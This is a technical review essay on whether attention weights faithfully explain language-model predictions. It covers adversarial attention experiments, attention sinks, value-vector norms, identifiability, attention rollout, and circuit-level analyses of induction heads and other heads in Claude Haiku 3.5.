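The first was whether a task needs attention at all. They retrained each model with uniform weights, so that every word counted equally. On the two news datasets, this lowered F1 by less than 0.01. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive labels that are right. They dropped both datasets, reasoning that attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it. That may be too hasty, because a model trained with attention can come to depend on it even if another model could have done without it. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) found in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*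 that using uniform weights throughout training lowered accuracy on IMDb by 0.8 points, while imposing them on a model that had already learned its own weights lowered it by 6.3 points.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, to find out how much attention varies by chance. It varied surprisingly little on SST but a lot for patients without diabetes, so the very different patterns that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less remarkable than they seem.

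For the third test, they took the LSTM's attention weights and froze them into a simpler model that processes each word alone. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this model too. The fourth test was to train a whole LSTM to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. For each text, this adversary minimised

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\Vert\,\alpha_b)$$

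where $\hat y$ is the predicted distribution over labels, $\alpha$ is the row of attention weights, $a$ and $b$ stand for the adversary and the original (base) model, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the attention to differ. The table shows the results for the four remaining datasets, including the most accurate adversary whose average JS divergence from the original was above 0.4.

| | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
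|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, LSTM with learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| F1, LSTM with uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| F1, simple model with uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| F1, simple model learning its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| F1, simple model with the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| F1, simple model with an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
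| F1, best adversary | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| JS divergence of its attention from the original | 0.409 | 0.481 | 0.514 | 0.405 |
| Total variation of its output from the original | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.014 |

The adversaries' results considerably support Jain and Wallace. A JS divergence of 0.405 means that at least 58% of the attention weight moved on average, and 0.514 means at least 74%, yet the models remained about as accurate as before. Chance would produce much smaller shifts, since an LSTM trained only to imitate the predictions, with $\lambda$ at zero, differed from the original by 0.04 to 0.10. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention is easy to manipulate in most of these tasks, but say the text-by-text search greatly exaggerated how easy it is, because a trained adversary had to depart further from the original predictions to reach the same divergence. On one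 film review, the search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words more than 0.1 each.

Their best evidence for attention comes from the simple model, which did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On three of the four datasets, it did much worse with an adversary's weights. But those adversaries were more extreme than the ones in the last three rows, with divergences of about 0.58 to 0.65, and the diabetes adversary's own F1 had already dropped to 0.690. The reasoning also has a gap. The simple model benefits from weights on words that are informative by themselves, whereas an LSTM could gather its evidence at a full stop and attend to it there. Its weights would then accurately show where it read from but be useless to a model given only the full stop. The test therefore shows that ordinary training tends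 to put weight on informative words, which is a fact about the task as much as about the model.

In their conference talk on this work, Wiegreffe and Pinter summarised it as three conditions for faithful attention: the model needs attention to perform well, the attention is hard to manipulate, and the weights remain useful out of context. They said the results depended heavily on the task. Other tests of faithfulness have the same problem. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how to validate faithfulness as an open question, because researchers rely on indirect measures with different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

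### Whether a second pattern refutes the first

Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the same negative rating, so a heat map that highlights either one is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can be one explanation among several. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses that reply to justify showing which sentences of a court case a model attended to, though it sensibly also checks how the predictions change when those sentences are missing.

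The reply works for the reading claim but not for the reweighting claim. The model did read mostly from the position of "waste", and the second pattern doesn't change that. But the second pattern does refute the reweighting claim for that review, because the output would have been the same if the model had read from somewhere else.

A whole adversarial model can match another model's predictions with different attention maps, but this alone does not show that the maps are unfaithful. The two models may reach the same answers by different reasoning, and each map could then be accurate for its own model. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the argument for unfaithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The adversarial model does show that we cannot infer from a model's good predictions that it attends to the words a person would choose.

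Some alternative patterns are more troubling than others. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that on the question-answering data, the alternative pattern often moved to another occurrence of the right answer in the text, which is also a good reason for the prediction. Attention on "was" looks absurd by comparison, but only if the hidden state at "was" contains nothing except that word.

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) draw on the philosophy of science to argue that attention weights can never give a causal explanation, though they agree that a counterintuitive pattern may still be a true cause. Their account of causation requires an experimenter to change one factor "surgically" while holding the other relevant factors constant, and they think this is impossible for attention because it depends on all the earlier layers. This seems too strong for the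 models in question. Jain and Wallace did hold the hidden states constant, and the weights had no other route to the output, so the experiment was a fair test of what the weights do. The argument by Grimsley and colleagues is stronger when applied to words. Changing the weight at the position of "waste" is not the same as changing the word itself, whose influence has already spread to other positions.

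### Why the predictions barely moved, and the case for fragile ones

That spreading of information explains much of the dispute. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) measures how similar a text's hidden states are by averaging their cosine similarity to their mean. This average was between 0.43 and 0.77 in ordinary LSTM classifiers, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. A weighted average of similar vectors is much the same whatever the weights are, so shuffling the attention weights changes little. These models also gave 28.6% of their attention to punctuation on Yelp reviews, where punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens.

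Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, give a way to see the effect one word at a time. The final layer is linear and the attention weights sum to 1, so

$$W\sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b=\sum_t \alpha_t\,(W h_t+b)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at word $t$, and $W$ and $b$ belong to the final layer. The model's score for a text is therefore the weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would get alone. In an ordinary classifier, most of those scores were close to the overall prediction, even at neutral words. On correctly classified news articles, a single hidden state gave an average probability of 0.887, where 0.5 would be neutral. A negative verdict was probably available at "was" in much the same way, and attending there was a perfectly good method of reading it.

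Tutek and Šnajder conclude that fragile predictions favour interpretability. If a prediction breaks when the attention changes, fewer patterns are compatible with it, and the one the model used is more informative. They made predictions more fragile by penalising the distance between each hidden state and the embedding of its word. With this penalty, the average probability on the news data dropped to 0.615. On IMDb, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 43.3 points (on a scale of 100), compared with 13.4 without the penalty, while F1 with the learned weights fell only from 88.3 to 87.1.

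*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* reached a similar result by penalising similarity among the hidden states. On Yelp, accuracy went from 95.6% to 95.4%, and the share of attention on punctuation fell to 3.1%. Accuracy dropped more on the CNN questions, from 63.1% to 58.2%. Human judges preferred the new attention maps in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset, which is evidence that the maps are plausible but not that they are faithful.

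Fragility is probably necessary for the reweighting claim, but not sufficient. On the anaemia data, one of Tutek and Šnajder's models fell from an F1 of 91.0 to zero under uniform attention, so it no longer identified any positive cases. The most likely reason is that the change pushed every text to the same side of the decision boundary. That would show that the model needs attention weights roughly like its usual ones, but not that the highlighted words were the reason for any particular decision. Fragility also doesn't guard against deliberate deception. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) showed that developers can train accurate models to display misleading attention maps.

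### What carries over to transformers

Predictions were insensitive to attention partly because of the task. When a classifier reads a single text, its query is a fixed vector learned in training, and Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention is then little more than a gate on each word. When there are two texts, the query comes from one and the model uses it to look up information in the other. Shuffling the trained attention weights lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on IMDb, but by 41.0 points on SNLI (from 75.7%) and 54.8 points on the CNN questions (from 63.4%). A translation model also lost nearly all its performance.

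Transformers compute their queries from the input, so they resemble the second group. Vashishth and colleagues confirmed this with BERT, an early transformer language model. Its accuracy fell substantially when they shuffled the attention weights of successive layers, even on single texts. The finding that attention hardly matters therefore doesn't carry over to transformers. But shuffling whole layers is a drastic change, and the drop in accuracy doesn't show that any one head's heat map identifies the reason for an output.

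The labelling problem carries over to transformers and gets worse, because a single LSTM was enough to spread a verdict across a whole text and a transformer mixes information between positions at every layer. Depth may also make the last attention layer less informative. When Tutek and Šnajder stacked more LSTM layers beneath the attention, shuffling the attention weights lowered performance on IMDb by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three, although they describe these experiments as preliminary.

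The experiments are harder to repeat in transformers. The 2019 models had only one row of attention weights, which could be replaced while leaving everything else alone. Changing the pattern in one layer of a transformer also affects the later layers, as removing a head does. The criterion for "the same prediction" needs rethinking too. Serrano and Smith warned that a changed decision is too coarse a signal for language models, because almost any edit can alter the most likely next word and many such changes are trivial. Dangal and Shakya observe that the earlier studies mostly concerned classifiers. They shift attention inside language models and check whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction, an approach discussed in a later section.

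## Why a large attention weight can have little effect

In the classifiers in the last section, attention weights often had little effect because the vectors they averaged were so similar. In a transformer, a large weight can also lose its effect at several other points between the softmax and the output.

### The length of the value vector

In the "dull slow film" example, "film" contributed more than "slow" despite its smaller weight, because its value vector was longer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, built a correction on this point and tested it. Everything a head does after the softmax is linear, so its output at position $i$ is a sum with one term per token:

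$$y_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the head's input at token $j$, $W_V$ and $b_V$ produce the value vector, and $W_O$ maps it back to the width of the residual stream. Kobayashi and colleagues measure a token's contribution by the length of $w_{ij}f(x_j)$ instead of $w_{ij}$ alone. For a whole layer, they add a token's vectors over all heads before taking the length, so opposite contributions from two heads cancel.

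Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's input includes a special token at the start and a separator after each paragraph. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that many heads give the separator very large weights, and that changing those weights made no difference to BERT's predictions of hidden words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's transformed vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are larger, with a Spearman correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. The correlation was −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for everything else. BERT also discounts common words by giving them shorter vectors, which a heat map of attention weights doesn't show. The rarer a word was, the longer its vector tended to be (a correlation of 0.75), whereas rarity and attention weight were almost unrelated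 (0.06).

The correction also helped to recover which German word corresponds to which English word in a translation model. In the best layer, picking the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and picking the one with the largest contribution gave 25.0%. A program built for word alignment had an error rate of 28.4%. This is good evidence that taking vector lengths into account removes noise, although the test measures agreement with a reference alignment, not the effect of removing a word.

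The correction still doesn't account for direction. Suppose that in the "dull slow film" example, the model's output is the first entry of the head's output minus the second, which is the dot product of the head's output with $u=(1,-1)$.

| Token | Weight | Length of weight × value | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.665 | 0.665 | +0.665 |
| slow | 0.245 | 0.245 | −0.245 |
| film | 0.090 | 0.382 | 0 |

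"Film" ranks last by weight and second by length, but it has no direct effect on this output because its value vector (3, 3) points in a direction that the output does not depend on.

### Attention sinks

The separator in BERT is an early example of an attention sink. In models that generate text, the first token, which is the usual sink, is often a special marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that this marker received almost 80% of all attention on a typical prompt in the largest Llama 3.1 model. They also counted the heads that gave it an average weight of at least 0.8:

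| Model | Layers | Heads | Share of heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

The usual explanation starts with the softmax, which can't produce a row of zeros. A head that responds to one specific pattern must still place a total weight of 1 somewhere when the pattern is absent. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning marker, which acts as a sink. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream unless the previous token is an apostrophe. A weight near 1 on the sink therefore usually means that the head is having very little effect.

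Barbero and colleagues go further and argue that deep models need such idle heads. Each attention layer averages information across positions, and many rounds of averaging make the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. They derive an upper limit on how strongly one token can influence another across the network. This limit grows with the products of attention weights along every path between the two tokens, so attention to a sink lowers it by leaving less weight for those paths. When they replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the network without the beginning marker.

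That experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the marker may simply have broken the model. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always in first place, and leaving it out removed the sink but also raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. In a cleaner experiment, they trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different text lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on texts of 128 tokens and became common as the texts got longer, while the losses stayed comparable. A sink also formed on the first token in models trained without any marker there, so the sink depends on the position rather than the word.

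The first token contributes little but gets high attention scores. A score depends on the lengths of the query and the key and on the angle between them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that the first token's key is short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough for the token to outscore the others. The direction seems to come from a few enormous entries in the residual stream at that position, known as massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they appear abruptly within one layer. In Llama-2-7B, according to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), the first token's vector grows suddenly around layer 2, and its attention weight jumps at the same point. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) links massive activations to high attention weights through the rescaling that the model applies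 to each vector before attention. After rescaling, a vector with a few huge entries is almost the same whatever the text.

Some newer architectures give heads another way to switch off. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the head's output $r$ by a gate that the model computes from the current token's vector $x$:

$$r' = r\odot\sigma(xW_g)$$

The function $\sigma$ outputs numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In models with 15 billion parameters, the gate cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. Other proposals replace the softmax with a function whose weights don't have to sum to 1.

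A version with a single gate value per head and another with the gate on the value vectors had massive activations of similar size (98 and 125, down from 1,053). But the first token kept 7.3% of the attention in the per-head version and 29.7% in the value-gated version, so the activations don't determine the sink by themselves. If a gated model predicts text better without a sink, sinks can't be necessary, though heads may well need some way to stay idle.

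Gating makes attention heat maps look more meaningful, but the maps don't show the gate values. The average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' best model was 0.116, so a weight of 0.6 may have little effect because the gate is nearly closed. Each entry of the head's output has its own gate value, so the gate can also change which token contributes most.

In models without gates, people often drop the first token and rescale the remaining attention weights in the row. A row of (0.99, 0.008, 0.002) then becomes (0.8, 0.2), which looks like the row of an active head that concentrates its attention on one token. Multiplying the original weights by the lengths of the vectors they scale avoids this problem, because an idle head's contributions all stay small.

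### Different weights with the same output

Even when every value vector has a large norm, different attention weights can give the same head output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, for long enough texts, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output.

The proof counts equations. Suppose a head reads from $n$ tokens and its value vectors have $d_v$ entries. A change $\delta_j$ in each weight leaves the output alone, and keeps the sum of the weights at 1, if

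$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0\quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j\delta_j=0$$

Changing the $n$ attention weights without changing their sum or the head's output means satisfying $d_v+1$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns. If $n$ is greater than $d_v+1$, there are at least $n-d_v-1$ independent directions in which the weights can change. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them non-negative. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 512 tokens has at least 447 such directions.

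We can show this in the example by adding a fourth word whose value vector is the average of the other three, (4/3, 4/3). If the weights are 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, moving 0.09 from each of the first three words to the fourth gives 0.51, 0.11, 0.01 and 0.37. The fourth word now has the second-largest weight, behind "dull", but the head's output is unchanged.

The theorem guarantees that alternative weights exist, but not that they differ much from the original ones. A row with nearly all its weight on one token may allow hardly any change. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raises a different objection, that an alternative should count only if the head's queries and keys could have produced it. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to hand-made weights. But as with the alternative patterns for recurrent classifiers, the reading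 claim still holds and the reweighting claim fails, regardless of how the other weights were produced.

Brunner and colleagues propose *effective attention*, which removes the part of each row of weights that has no effect on the head's output and keeps only the part at right angles to it. In BERT, raw and effective attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and correlated less as texts got longer. In effective attention, the middle layers no longer had a peak on the separator, and the last few layers no longer had one on punctuation. This agrees with the results from vector lengths, which is reassuring because the methods differ.

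Effective attention has its own drawbacks. Its weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) changes the projection so that the weights sum to 1. Brunner and colleagues had considered this but decided against it because the resulting weights again include parts that have no effect on the output. Kobayashi and colleagues add that effective attention removes only what cancels completely, so a token with a very short vector can keep its full weight.

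### Weights have no sign

"Slow" has the second-largest weight in the example and pushes the output down. An attention map can't show the direction of that effect, because the softmax gives only positive numbers. A reader who sees "good service" and "horrible garbage" both highlighted in a negative review can guess which phrase counted against the verdict, but only because they know what the words mean in English.

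Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. For each input, they took the token $x^*$ that an explanation ranked highest, removed it, and computed the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

They counted a violation when the explanation gave the token a positive weight but the model's confidence rose without it. They removed tokens in three ways (deleting them, blanking them, or setting their attention weights to zero) and averaged the results. The table gives violation rates for restaurant and shop reviews (Yelp), news topics (AG News) and questions about images (VQA).

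| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The gradient here is the rate at which the output changes as the attention weight increases, so it can be negative. For 28% to 40% of inputs, the model would have been more confident without the token that received the most attention. Multiplying weights by vector lengths did about as badly, as expected, since neither weights nor lengths can be negative.

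Using the size of the gradient (third row of the table) removes at least a third of the violations, even though size has no sign. Some of the improvement must therefore come from choosing a different top token rather than labelling the same token correctly. The test is rather blunt, since it counts a rise in confidence of 0.001 as much as one of 0.3. But it detects violations that common measures miss. Liu and colleagues found that sufficiency scores were nearly the same for inputs with and without violations.

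Multiplying an attention weight by its gradient can correct for sign, but the gradient describes the effect of a very small change in the weight, which can differ from the effect of removing a token. This correction also worked less well in transformers than in simpler attention models, and violations increased for almost all the methods as Liu and colleagues added layers.

### What gradients and deletions add in a one-layer model

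If a model is small enough, we can write down exactly what attention leaves out. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) analyses a text classifier with one attention layer. The classifier's output is a weighted sum of the entries of the attention head's output. The paper compares attention with two explanations computed after training. The first is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to a word's embedding. The second is LIME, which replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, giving each word a coefficient.

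With one head, let $u$ be the final layer's weights, so that the output is $u\cdot r$, and let $s_t$ be the attention score of word $t$. Taking the dot product of their gradient with the word's embedding, a common way to get one number per word, gives

$$G_t = w_t\big[\,u\cdot v_t + s_t\,u\cdot(v_t-r)\,\big]$$

The first term is the word's direct contribution, shown in the last column of the "dull slow film" table. The second arises because changing a word also changes its key. If the word then matches the query better, it takes weight from the other words. This raises the output only if the word's value vector increases the output more than the average $r$ does. With the query held fixed, the example gives 1.44 for "dull", −0.59 for "slow" and 0 for "film".

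LIME's coefficient for a word that occurs once in a long text is approximately

$$L_t \approx \tfrac32\,u\cdot\big(w_t v_t-\tilde w_t\tilde v_t\big)$$

where $\tilde v_t$ is the placeholder's value vector at that position and $\tilde w_t$ is the weight it would get in a text made up entirely of placeholders. With several heads, both formulas become averages over the heads.

The attention weight multiplies the whole gradient and the first part of the LIME coefficient, which helps explain why attention correlated well with the gradient in Jain and Wallace's simplest models. But if $u\cdot v_t$ is zero, the word contributes nothing directly, however large its weight. In one of Lopardo and colleagues' examples, every method identified "questionable" as significant in a review, but only attention ranked "popular" as the most important word.

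They conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than attention weights. The formulas show that both methods take more of the model into account, but also that they measure different things. LIME has no term for shifting weight between words, and its coefficients depend on the placeholder's contribution, so a word that contributes about as much as the placeholder gets a coefficient near zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method rests on assumptions of this kind. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Replacing attention with a gradient or deletion method accounts for the value vectors and the sign, but the user still has to choose among methods that often disagree.

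The model also has no feed-forward layers and no skip connections, which carry a vector past a layer unchanged. In a deeper network, the attention weight is not a common factor in the gradient, because a word can affect the output through many heads and positions.

### Mixing across layers

In later layers, attention to a position may not be attention mainly to the word originally there, because the vector at that position also carries information from other words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to the vector at each position in BERT. The word originally at a position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector there after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, some other word contributed more than the original one.

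The original word could still usually be recovered, however. A linear map trained to convert last-layer vectors back to input embeddings identified the right word 93% of the time, when the nearest word in the sentence was taken as its answer. So a heat map's labels are mostly right about which word a position started from, but that word may be a small part of the information the head takes from that position.

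Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) go further in *LLMs Explain't*, concluding that positions in deep layers no longer correspond to words. They had hoped to find heads that link a specific word to a general one, such as "Labradoodle" to "dog", but gave up on the method. By the middle layers, the cosine similarity between a position's vector and its original embedding had dropped substantially. This doesn't quite support their conclusion, because a low cosine can mean that the model stores the word's identity in another form. Brunner and colleagues also saw the vectors move away from their embeddings, but a linear map brought most of them back.

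Abdelhalim and colleagues' other finding is more damaging to heat maps. They shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the maps still looked linguistically structured. If a map can look sensible after its input has been scrambled, a sensible appearance is no evidence that the map is right. The paper gives no numbers for these attention experiments and doesn't name the models, so it is hard to know how general the result is.

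The best-known correction for mixing is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020. It follows weights through all the layers to estimate how much of each input word reaches each final position. For layer $l$, one averages the attention patterns of all heads into $\bar A^{(l)}$, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)},\qquad \hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\big(\bar A^{(l)}+I\big)$$

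The factor of one half keeps each row's sum at 1. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the second attends to the first with a weight of 0.6 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2. Adding the identity and halving turns these weights into 0.3 and 0.1. The first token's share in the final vector at position 2 is then $0.1+0.9\times0.3=0.37$, compared with 0.2 in the last layer's map alone.

Rollout gives equal weight to the attention layer and the skip connection, weights all heads equally, and ignores value vectors and feed-forward layers. It therefore has the same problems of length and sign, and it gives the same map whichever output is being explained. Sinks make rollout less reliable in models with a causal mask, because the first token attends only to itself and any share of the attribution that reaches it stays there. If every other token gives the first token a weight of 0.8, each layer moves 40%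 of the remaining share to it, and after ten layers all the other tokens together have 0.6% left.

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, try to improve rollout for image classifiers, where the tokens are image patches. They argue that averaging heads obscures the few informative ones, so they run rollout separately for each head, keep only values well above that head's mean, and combine the results (a later section covers methods that learn how much each head should count). A second version first multiplies the attention weights by gradients, so that the resulting importance map is specific to one class. They tested both versions on photographs of Mexican buildings by removing patches from most to least important and tracking the model's confidence. A lower average confidence means a better ranking. Ordinary rollout scored 0.345, the filtered version 0.323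 and the version with gradients 0.282.

The filter thus helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from the gradients. Running rollout head by head also assumes that head 3 of one layer is linked to head 3 of the next. This is odd because head numbering is arbitrary, and each head reads from a residual stream that all the earlier heads have written to.

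## What the patterns of single heads reveal about how a model works

Many of the problems described so far arise when someone reads a weight without knowing what the head copies, or combines the patterns of hundreds of heads into one map. Attention patterns are much more informative when researchers study one head at a time to work out why it attends to particular tokens and what it does with the information from them. The best case for reading attention comes from this work, much of it by researchers at Anthropic.

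### The two halves of a head

A head has four learned matrices, for queries, keys, values and the output. Elhage and colleagues point out that they only ever act in two pairs. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the token doing the reading and $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, both written as columns, then

$$s_j=\frac{x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \text{output from token } j = w_j\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

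where $W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$. The query-key half determines where the head looks, and the output-value half determines what it copies from there.

The output-value half of a head doesn't use the token the head attends from, which leads to a particular kind of error. In a one-layer model, a head might attend from "in" to an earlier "keep" and raise the probability of "mind", and attend from "at" to "keep" and raise the probability of "bay". Since its output depends only on "keep", it raises the probability of both words in both places, so it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors, and someone who knew where the head attends and what it copies could have predicted them.

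If a model has a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers, a head's attention pattern and output-value circuit together describe exactly what the head contributes. In deeper models, an earlier head can change the queries, keys or values of a later one. Its effect on later keys matters most for interpreting attention patterns.

### Induction heads

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". Language models do this with induction heads, which complete sequences that have appeared earlier in the text:

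1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head reads from the word before. At "Sally", it writes the information that the preceding token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches keys at positions where the preceding token was "Aunt", so "Sally" gets a high score.
3. The output-value half copies what it finds there and makes "Sally" more likely as the next token.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) restates these steps in terms of features, which are directions in the residual stream that represent properties of the text. A previous-token head turns a feature X into prev(X), meaning that X was present one token earlier. An induction head matches X in the query with prev(X) in the key, then turns the feature Y at that key's position into say(Y).

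Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help. The heads still attended to the tokens the account predicted. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) turned this test into a definition of induction heads. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must both attend to the token that followed the current one last time and make that token more likely to be predicted next.

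Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers and ablated heads more than 50,000 times to find out how much models depend on induction heads to predict later tokens from earlier ones. They describe their evidence as strong and causal for small models without feed-forward layers, but only correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from one artificial task. Ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

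Even here, the pattern is misleading about the first "Aunt". The induction head's row highlights "Sally" and may give that "Aunt" almost no weight, yet without it there would be no match to make the head attend to "Sally". Elhage and colleagues add that gradients can also fail to show its importance, because once a head has nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to the key barely changes the weight.

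### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Induction heads were easy to identify because researchers knew what to test. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to find out what other heads do across a wide range of ordinary text.

One head works like an induction head but matches similar sounds instead of identical tokens. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The main query-side feature was an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature was a line break after an "ee" sound. The output-value half then copied the line break, as in any induction head.

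The attention patterns of an early head show that it does three unrelated jobs. It attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model track line width. It also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the pieces of years, which the model splits after the first digit ("1" and "776"). The head's queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for the three jobs.

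The patterns and a breakdown of individual scores into features both suggested that the head attended strongly for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The explanations of the individual examples were correct, but the general rule inferred from them was wrong.

Another head was known for choosing the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. It seems to attend to content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as an answer, a sentiment label or the name of a speaker. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single general behaviour, but have no description precise enough to check against every example.

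The last head mostly attends between places, people and teams, and a few examples suggested that it links names that don't match rather than ones that belong together. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. Luger and colleagues then wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country when one of them was foreign. The country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

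In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for foreign ones, so the head suppresses matches between a country and its own cities.

This head also produced the weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" to "a" in the Zambia text described earlier. The mismatch was between Ivory Coast and the Zambia-related features that an earlier head had written at the "a". An induction head relies on an earlier head in the same way, since "Sally" is a match only because an earlier head wrote something there. Either weight would look arbitrary to someone who saw only the tokens.

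Swapping in "Zambia" cut this weight to 0.08. Luger and colleagues also tried Lusaka, the Zambian capital, which gave 0.10, and the other 51 African countries, which gave a median of 0.27. That median is well above 0.08 but far below the original 0.87, so a mismatch of countries can explain only part of the original weight. Luger and colleagues also describe their account of this head as partial. Many of the ordinary texts in which it is active don't clearly fit the rule, and some aren't about places at all.

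### How a score splits into pairs of features

Luger and colleagues found the Zambia and Ivory Coast features with a method that Kamath and colleagues published in July 2025. The method breaks a single attention score into a sum of interactions, each between a feature at the query position and a feature at the key position.

It begins with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each residual stream vector as a sum of a small number of features from a large dictionary. People can usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The vectors at the two positions become

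$$x_q=\sum_i a_i f_i+e_q,\qquad x_j=\sum_m b_m f_m+e_j$$

where $f$ is a feature's direction, $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, and $e$ contains a constant and whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The score is linear in each vector, so multiplying out gives

$$s_j=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_i\sum_m a_i b_m\,f_i^\top W_{QK} f_m+\text{terms with } e_q \text{ or } e_j$$

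The final step is to sort the terms by size and read off the labels of the largest.

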